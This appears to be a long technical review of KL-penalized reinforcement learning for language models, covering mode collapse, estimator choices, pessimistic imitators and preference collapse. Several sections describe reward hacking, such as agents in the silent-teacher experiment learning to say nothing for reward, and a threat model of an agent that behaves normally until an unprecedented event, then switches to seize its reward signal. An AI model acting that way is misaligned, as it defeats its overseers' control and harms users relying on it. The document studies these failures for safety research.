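Direction matters even more for behaviours that are almost absent from the reference. Kwa and colleagues found a nonsense sequence with a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama and a proxy reward 2.57 above the average. Suppose every other response scored exactly the average, and $\beta$ were 0.01. Under reverse KL, the reward would multiply the sequence's odds by $e^{257}$, far too little to offset a starting probability of $e^{-1339.7}$. The forward KL optimum would give the sequence a probability of 99.6%. Training would have to find the sequence first, which is unlikely, but the forward penalty would do almost nothing to discourage it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the forward optimum even puts probability on responses the reference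 can never produce, if their reward is high enough.

So direction has a large effect whenever rewards differ. This qualifies GX-Chen and colleagues' original claim that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. The version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR states more carefully that the type of penalty helps determine the target, and that in common settings both types tend to produce targets concentrated on one high-reward region.

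### Experiments on collapse, and a proposed fix

GX-Chen and colleagues first checked the formulas on a toy policy over 100 possible tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference gave the tokens in the first group about 6.7 times the probability of those in the second. The reverse KL formula predicts that the optimum switches from the first group to the second when $\beta$ falls below $0.25/\ln 6.7\approx0.13$. In the experiment, the trained policy gave more probability to the first group at $\beta=0.15$ and to the second at $\beta=0.10$. They therefore describe $\beta$ as a knob for choosing between answers with higher rewards and answers that are more likely under the reference. With both reverse and forward KL, some settings of $\beta$ kept both groups.

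They then asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, most often 1, which the base model already preferred.

The formula explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers, so a run that settles on 2 can't have reached the optimum. A run that settles entirely on 1 has overshot it too, unless the base model almost never produced 2. A likelier explanation is that chance in sampling can decide the outcome, because the reward favours neither number and a small $\beta$ pulls the model back only weakly. In a similar result from Clark and colleagues, the model's choice between two equally rewarded wordings depended on the random seed.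 Even when an objective's optimum is varied, a finite amount of training may not produce varied output.

Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum treats all good responses alike. It sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good response and chooses an anchor $z$, the good response that the reference finds most probable. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

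$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

and responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. Putting $\bar R$ into the exponential tilt cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and leaves $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$, the same value for every good response. The change can be tiny. For a correct answer 15 times less likely than the anchor, the bonus at $\beta=0.01$ is 0.027. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled responses.

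With MARA, many runs on the number task learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations against a reward model. They then sampled ten answers to each of a set of creative prompts, scored them with a second reward model, and estimated how many distinct ideas they contained:

| Training method | Score from the second reward model | Distinct ideas in ten answers |
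|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of ideas, so only the forward version differs clearly from ordinary training. By another measure, how much the answers differ in meaning, every trained model was less varied than the untrained one, including both MARA models. In a drug-design task with 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct molecules above a quality threshold and the standard method found 6,569, but MARA's molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

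MARA also removes some of the protection that reverse KL provides. Its bonus exactly offsets the low probability that the reference gives a high-reward response, so a strange response that the reward model wrongly scores highly becomes as probable at the optimum as the best ordinary answer. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the method amounts to selectively relaxing the KL penalty for high-reward responses. This is sensible when a reliable checker assigns the reward. With a flawed reward model, MARA also relaxes the penalty for wrongly rewarded responses that the reference's low probability might have kept out.

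### When the code penalises something else

The formulas assume that training optimises the penalty its developers wrote down. KL(policy ‖ reference) is an average over the policy's samples, so changing the policy changes both which responses it samples and the log-ratio of each one. If developers put a sampled KL estimate straight into the loss, automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the samples as fixed and computes only the second effect. Tang and Munos showed that this effect averages zero for the plain log-ratio. All of the penalty's restraint then comes from the first effect, which the software leaves out.

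The popular lower-variance estimate restrains the policy almost by accident. Let $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Practitioners call the plain estimate, $-\log r$, K1, and the lower-variance one, $r-1-\log r$, K3. Since $r$ averages 1 over the policy's samples, adding $r-1$ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. But the gradient of this extra term doesn't average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla r]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r\,\nabla\log\pi]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

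The extra term, $r-1$, produces a forward KL penalty. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any number would leave the estimate of reverse KL unbiased but scale the penalty by that number.

Developers can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, so that a response with a high KL estimate gets a lower reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimates in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with the initial model as the reference and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. The table shows the penalty under each combination when the policy makes a single choice, and what happened in training.

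| Estimate and position | Penalty in the single-step case | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| K1 in the loss | none, only added noise | unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | full or partial collapse in every run |
| K3 in the loss | forward KL | stable |

The penalty in the third row follows from the gradient above. Subtracting K3 from the reward gives the correct reverse KL gradient plus the extra term's contribution, here with the opposite sign. Training then lowers reverse KL while raising forward KL. A policy that drops one of the reference's behaviours has a small reverse KL and a very large forward KL, so this penalty rewards the deletion without limit. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses to high bias and variance, and the algebra indicates that the bias is towards higher forward KL.

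K3 in the loss differs from forward KL over whole responses because it compares the models' next-token predictions on partial responses written by the policy, whereas forward KL would use ones written by the reference. K3 therefore preserves alternative next tokens at each point the policy still reaches, but it doesn't directly protect the continuation of a refusal that the policy no longer starts.

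A penalty in the loss also treats each token separately. Suppose the policy and the reference are equally likely to open an answer with a particular word, but continue very differently after it. The penalty doesn't discourage that opening word, although choosing it leads to all the later divergence. Tang and Munos show that the correct gradient penalises each token for the divergence that follows it, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same.

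Subtracting K1 from the reward does this, and Shah and colleagues got their best results that way. Yao and colleagues, however, found that a KL penalty in the reward made training collapse on all three models they tried. The results probably differ because of the algorithm. Shah and colleagues used RLOO for these runs, while Yao and colleagues used GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the KL term, and the division rescales those differences to a standard size regardless of $\beta$. The penalty therefore applies at full strength on prompts where the policy is already doing well.

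Yao and colleagues solve this by rescaling the rewards first and then subtracting, at each token, $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Trained this way, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 45% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 22% when trained with the usual penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the usual penalty, solving 51% of the same problems compared with 42%.

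### Which direction works better in training?

The direction makes little difference while a policy stays close to the reference. If a behaviour goes from 10% of responses to 12%, reverse KL is 0.0021 nats and forward KL is 0.0020. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, once with a correct reverse KL gradient and once with K3 in the loss. The two runs gained about the same reward for a given KL. They suggest that training didn't move the policy far enough for the direction to matter. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, the correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, but the K3 version made little progress.

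Reverse KL performed better in Shah and colleagues' comparison. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen models trained with K1 in the reward scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology than those trained with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But these runs differ in more than direction, because K1 in the reward also penalises tokens for later divergence, which K3 in the loss does not do.

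Yao and colleagues compared the directions more directly, using their own method with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a frozen reference. With the K3 estimator, the model solved more problems under reverse KL than under forward KL on five of six mathematics benchmarks. On MATH500, it solved 85% within 16 attempts under reverse KL and 76% under forward KL. The exception was AIME 2025, where it solved 12% under reverse KL and 19% under forward KL. When they subtracted an average from the KL term, forward KL also did better on MATH500. They conclude that reverse KL works better in their setting, probably because forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for mathematics.

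Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose forward KL for the same kind of task in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They noticed that GRPO gradually eliminates low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", although these words often open a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general made matters worse because it also promoted words irrelevant to the problem.

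One method measures forward KL from a filtered copy of the policy itself. At each position, the copy drops every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest. The penalty applies only where the policy has sampled an unusually improbable token that passed the filter, in a response with a below-average reward. It discourages training from pushing the probabilities of such tokens towards zero. With Qwen3-14B-Base, the method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 percentage points above earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it for 3,000 steps without collapsing.

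These results do not conflict, because the two forward KL penalties use quite different references. Yao and colleagues' penalty compares the policy with a frozen model. If that is the untrained model, which solved only 13% of AIME 2024 problems in 16 attempts, then on hard problems forward KL mostly requires the policy to keep making the same failed attempts, while reverse KL lets it abandon them with little penalty. Huang and colleagues' filtered copy contains only outputs that are currently likely under the policy, so the policy can cover all of them with little penalty and keep useful alternatives available.

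The filtered copy also changes as the policy changes, so a policy could stay close to it at every step and still end up far from the initial model. Huang and colleagues' penalty can therefore preserve exploration without limiting how far the policy's behaviour eventually drifts.

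## What if the reference model only imitates the behaviour we trust?

Freezing the reference model stops this gradual drift, because the penalty always measures from the same starting point. But a frozen reference still only imitates the people who wrote the demonstrations, and it can be wrong about what they would do. In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues work out how much protection the KL penalty loses as a result.

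### Near the same reference, infinitely far apart

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to the reference model but far from each other. Physical distance does obey it, which is why two houses within a kilometre of the same station can't be more than two kilometres apart. Cohen and colleagues state in Proposition 1 of their paper that the policy and the trusted policy can both be as close as you like to the reference while KL(policy ‖ trusted policy) is infinite.

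A coin is enough to prove it. Let heads stand for something that careful demonstrators never do, so the trusted policy always produces tails. The reference has learned this imperfectly and produces heads 5% of the time. The policy copies the reference exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference})=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{reference})=\ln\frac{1}{0.95}\approx0.051,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{trusted})=\infty.$$

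The last value is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the demonstrators never do. If they did it once in a billion times, the value would be only 0.84 nats, even though the policy would still do it 50 million times as often. A budget of 0.1 nats from the reference would let the policy raise that frequency from 5% to about 17%.

The way developers train imitators makes this gap likely. Training a model to predict the demonstrators' actions minimises the forward KL, KL(trusted ‖ reference), which rises only a little when the model gives some probability to actions the demonstrators never take. Good imitation therefore does not limit KL(policy ‖ trusted), the quantity that matters for safety.

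### A switch that no demonstration can rule out

Theorem 1 concerns an idealised reference, a Bayesian imitator. The imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose their actions, each with a prior weight. As it observes the demonstrators, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted their actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

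Cohen and colleagues use a version called Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program $\ell$ bits long has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This makes Occam's razor precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

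Suppose trusted people took all the actions up to some point, and an RL agent now takes over with a limit on its KL divergence from the model that imitates them. Then an event $E$ happens for the first time, such as an opportunity to email the White House or the start of a new decade.

For any program $s$ that predicts the demonstrators, there is a second program $s'$ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and from then on predicts the actions of a policy $\pi^{*}$ that earns almost the highest possible reward. $s'$ needs extra code to recognise $E$, compute the reward, specify how high a reward to aim for, and search for a policy that achieves it. If this code is $\Delta$ bits long, the prior weight of $s'$ is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $s$.

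Until $E$ happens, $s$ and $s'$ make identical predictions, so no number of demonstrations can favour one over the other. Their relative weights are still what they were at the start. The same holds for every program $s$, so programs that switch to $\pi^{*}$ hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator $\xi$ therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^{*}$ gives it. The log-ratio between them never exceeds $\Delta\ln 2$, and neither does its average:

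$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d.$$

Here $U$ is the reward function, $v$ the target reward, $\xi(h)$ the imitator's probability for the history so far, and $d$ a constant for the search procedure and a few if-statements. The target $v$ is adjustable, so one can choose it to make the product $v\,\xi(h)$ simple, perhaps at some cost in reward. (The theorem as printed divides by $\log 2$ where the proof multiplies by it, which gives a looser bound.)

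If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the switch requires at most 13.9 nats of KL over the agent's entire remaining life, however long that is. The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until $E$ happens, which keeps the KL at zero and leaves its whole KL budget for the switch.

The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were. Even if careful people would certainly never carry out some disastrous plan, a Bayesian imitator that has never seen them in the new situation can't give that plan a probability below $2^{-\Delta}$ if the plan is simple.

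Theorem 1 is about reward, and its result would be desirable if the reward function were perfect. But Cohen and colleagues assume a setting where near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could secure it permanently only by taking control of its reward signal away from people.

The size of $\Delta$ is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small but don't estimate it. The policies that Bai and colleagues trained typically stayed below 100 nats, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 144 bits, or 18 bytes. A planning procedure takes more than 18 bytes in most ordinary programming languages, so the theorem doesn't establish that such a switch would fit within 100 nats. However, the true KL may be well below the bound, and an agent that works for months under a KL limit on each response could accumulate far more than 100 nats.

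### More demonstrations help very slowly

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound either. Extra data helps only because simple events have already occurred, so the agent has to wait for a new event that takes longer to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the passage of time, because the arrival of step $T$ is always unprecedented. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number $T$, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions. After a billion steps, step $2^{30}$ is still to come, and describing it takes about 5 bits for the exponent 30, plus some overhead. After a billion billion steps, step $2^{60}$ is still to come, and its exponent takes about 6 bits. Squaring the amount of data therefore adds only about one bit,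 or 0.7 nats, to the bound for this kind of event.

Under Proposition 2, the simplest event could lie far in the future, possibly after the agent has stopped running. But the next timestep that is a power of two is never further away than the time already elapsed, so an agent doesn't have to wait long for an event that is simple enough. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time despite their developers' enormous datasets.

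### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model allows simple behaviour that people rarely show, using the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small classifier scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher's lines. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

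The researchers first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once an agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

They therefore built a hard limit into the policy. At each token, the network set the fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, and the software blended the network's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to match that fraction. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats for the whole episode and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

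The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies. An empty reply sounds neutral, so it earned 0.5. A long, delighted reply could earn at most 1, and several empty replies fit into the same number of tokens. These agents also changed from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agents with that budget used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

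GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First agent judged better | First agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points either way, but each budget had only three usable runs, so repeating the training could change the results by more than that.

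A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agents, which stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral, were more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the text.

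This guess is reasonable, but nobody tested it. Web text also contains blank worksheets and script templates in which a speaker's line is empty, so Mixtral may have learned from its data to expect silence. If so, the experiment's result would reflect the data more than the imitator's uncertainty.

The result supports two parts of the theory. The reference gave a noticeable probability to a simple behaviour that a good teacher would avoid, and RL found and amplified it. The experiment doesn't test whether near-optimal policies tend to be simple because, as the researchers point out, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It also had no agent that behaved normally until an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to test the theory directly.

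### Why the total matters more than the average per token

The agents incurred most of their KL in the first few responses. At the start of a conversation, Mixtral assigns a low probability to an empty line from the teacher. After several empty lines, it predicts more of them, because language models tend to continue the patterns in a text. The policy and the reference then assign similar probabilities to empty lines, so the log-ratios fall almost to zero.

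A longer conversation therefore lowers the average KL per token while increasing the share of the conversation that comes after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by training the agents further on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the KL per token. Empty responses stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The agent with 20 nats over 512 tokens gave empty responses more often than the one with 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both averaged about 0.039 nats per token.

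One recommendation is for developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token. A limit of 0.04 nats per token would allow 400 nats in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, which is enough for many one-off switches in behaviour. But with a fixed total, harmless rewording uses up more of the limit in a long answer than in a short one.

### How much depends on Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic, but they regard it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if something goes wrong even for this ideal, we should worry about the same problem in systems that come closer to it.

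Papers disagree about whether language models come closer to it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) takes the view in its title, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. It discusses evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, as measured by a practical compression algorithm. But any predictor favours whatever is short in some system of description, so a network's preference for simplicity needn't be the preference for short programs that Theorem 1 relies on.

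However, the proof only needs a reference model that gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the demonstrators will behave as usual until $E$ and then pursue the reward, not all of Solomonoff induction. A neural network might give this hypothesis far less weight than its short program would suggest. It might also give it more, since web text contains many stories about characters who wait for the right moment to act.

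Theorem 1 also proves only that such a policy exists. Training would still have to find it, as with the exploits of heavy-tailed rewards, and to do so it would have to produce an agent that can plan well in a situation it has never encountered.

A plain imitator may still be safe, because sampling directly from it would seldom produce the switch. The danger comes from an optimiser that searches for the switch. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and rebuts six arguments to the contrary.

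### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues attribute the problem to the imitator rather than to KL, and argue that total variation distance would do worse even with a perfect imitation. They therefore propose a different reference model. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described a suitable one, which the later paper calls a pessimistic Bayesian imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

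Suppose an assistant has drafted an email, and three models of its user remain credible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the draft | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Revise it | 30% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Delete it | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the user | – | – | – | 10% |

If the three models have equal weight, an ordinary Bayesian imitator deletes the draft 1.7% of the time, so a policy can always delete it with a KL divergence of only 4.1 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion zero probability, so any policy that might delete the draft has infinite KL divergence from it.

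The guarantee follows from one inequality. If the true demonstrator is among the models in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the reference's probabilities raises the log-ratios, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\ge\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{trusted policy}).$$

A policy that stays within a KL budget from the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget from the demonstrator. This assurance, which the coin example lacked, does not correct the demonstrator's own faults.

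The policy must also be able to decline to act. In the email example, a policy that always acts has a KL of at least $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.105$ nats at that step alone. If the models disagree completely, taking any action makes the KL infinite, so asking is the only option.

A parameter $\alpha$ controls the size of the set. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true demonstrator has prior weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer, but it keeps more models in the set, so the imitator queries the demonstrator more often.

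Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem with about half a million possible demonstrators. It recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In one case, the demonstrator would have picked a certain combination of features 22% of the time. The credible models' estimates ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs, it averaged 487 requests for help per run, roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

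The theoretical promise is much weaker. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so requests for help must become rarer over time. But for the restaurant problem, with equal prior weights, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful for estimating how long a person would have to stay available.

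### Why nobody can build it yet

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be one of the models under consideration. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. Setting $\alpha$ requires an estimate of $w$, and they can offer no general guidance on how to get one. There is also no practical way to compute the set, because ordinary training produces a single network rather than a ranking of every credible model of the demonstrator.

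Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set. But if they share a mistake about what the demonstrators would do, the lowest of their probabilities will be wrong too. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using networks this way where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

Disagreement also accumulates over a long text. If the minimums add up to 99% at every token, the imitator has only a 0.7% chance of finishing a 500-token response without asking for help.

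A related method that developers can already run has the same difficulty. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several models, some of which may be unsafe. Their algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models would also be likely to produce it. If it accepts nothing after $R$ attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, where the user chooses $s$. With $s=1$ and a single attempt, the algorithm returns each response with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole responses.

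Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, and with four attempts it never abstained. But the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that for long free-form text the overlap can shrink exponentially with length.

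*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. It fine-tunes the reward model to give cautious scores and finds that policies do better without a KL penalty than with one. The penalty helped considerably with the ordinary reward model. If this result holds more widely, there is less need for a trustworthy reference, but the reward model has to give cautious scores to every response the policy might produce.

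A pessimistic reference would also restrict what a capable system can do. When the paper by Cohen and colleagues was discussed on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another pointed out that people can reasonably reward a result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept some of this restriction and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". They would also have the system ask its demonstrators whenever it is unsure what they would do, but people who couldn't have found the cure may not know how to answer.

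## Which faults does the reference model pass on?

Even if a reward model perfectly captured which of two answers people prefer, a policy trained on it with a KL penalty would still be biased towards answers the reference model makes more likely, because the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this bias distorts the result.

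### Multiplying two sets of odds

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$. The odds that a person prefers A are therefore $e^{r_A-r_B}$. With $\beta=1$, the exponential tilt multiplies the reference's odds by exactly this factor:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{people prefer }A)}{P(\text{people prefer }B)}.$$

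Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, 70% of people prefer the answer "coffee" to "tea", and the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time. The trained model's odds are the reference's odds (9 to 1) multiplied by people's odds (7 to 3), which gives 21 to 1, so it suggests coffee about 95% of the time. Training on a perfect reward has moved the model further from people's preferences than it started. Stopping the run early would leave it between 90% and 95%.

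As with the clarifying questions, KL ranks the policies in the wrong order. The trained model is 0.02 nats from the reference, while a policy that matched people's preferences would be 0.15 nats away.

A reference that already matches people's preferences causes the same problem. If it suggests coffee 70% of the time, the trained model suggests it 84% of the time. Bayes' rule lets us multiply a prior by new evidence, but this calculation counts the same preference twice, once from the text people wrote and once from their comparisons.

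Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't solve this, because it only changes the power, $1/\beta$, to which people's odds are raised. If the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time, the trained model will suggest it more than 90% of the time at every value of $\beta$, because the reward favours coffee too. If the reference instead suggested tea 90% of the time, the trained model would suggest coffee 21% of the time at $\beta=1$ and the correct 70% at $\beta\approx0.28$. But a question on which the reference or people leaned differently would need a different $\beta$.

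### How a minority disappears

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the trained model practically ignores a minority's preference. If the reference never gives one of two answers, the trained model never gives it, however many people prefer it. The effect is nearly the same if the reference suggests coffee rather than tea 99% of the time. Even if 70% of people prefer tea, the model trained with $\beta=1$ suggests coffee 98% of the time.

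At $\beta=0.1$, the same model would suggest tea 98% of the time, ignoring the 30% of people who prefer coffee. A strong penalty therefore tends to preserve the reference model's preferences, while a weak one tends to exaggerate the majority's.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. As reference models, both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If the extra tokens have a typical probability of 70%, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about 1,250 times less likely.

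This measurement probably exaggerates the loss of minority opinions. An opinion can be worded in many ways, so a particular wording of one opinion can be much more probable than a particular wording of another, even if the model expresses both opinions equally often. The bias still applies to opinions, though. If all the wordings of an opinion have the same reward, the formula holds for the total probability of each opinion.

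Whether a model should reproduce preferences in proportion to how many people hold them is also debatable. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But if 30% of people prefer a false answer to a factual question, designers would still want the model to give the true answer every time, which calls for a small $\beta$ or no penalty.

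### Why another divergence keeps the bias

Replacing KL with another $f$-divergence, which averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the reference's samples, leaves the reference in the formula. For any response with positive probability under the optimal policy, setting the derivative of the penalised objective equal to a constant $\lambda$ gives

$$r(y)-\beta f'\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)=\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big).$$

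The choice of $f$ changes how strongly reward affects the odds, but the reference's probability is always a factor. In the first coffee example, with only two possible answers, forward KL at $\beta=1$ gives 94% instead of 95%. Xiao and colleagues add that KL is the only member of the family for which the optimal policy would match people's preferences if the reference were uniform and $\beta$ were 1.

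Their solution is to remove the reference from the penalty. They looked for a regulariser whose optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, and found by solving a differential equation that it must be $-\log\pi(y)$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. One can check the result by rewriting the objective:

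$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{e^{r}}{Z}\Big)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_y e^{r(y)}.$$

The KL term is zero when the policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly.

However, this regulariser is seriously flawed for language because it treats every string of tokens as a possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Giving a sensible answer 20 more points of reward than a nonsensical one makes it only about 500 million times as likely, so most of the probability would still go to nonsense.

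Xiao and colleagues therefore reintroduce the reference model as a filter. Their practical method uses the entropy term where the reference model's probability is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and the usual KL term where it is lower. They tested thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5. These presumably apply to token probabilities, since hardly any whole response is that likely.

To evaluate the method, they measured the KL between the trained model's preference and the reward model's on pairs of responses, and called this the preference matching divergence. The table gives the results behind their headline figures, comparing ordinary training with the best threshold for each model and $\beta$.

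| Model | Regulariser | Preference matching divergence | Tokens per response | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, $\beta=1$ | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
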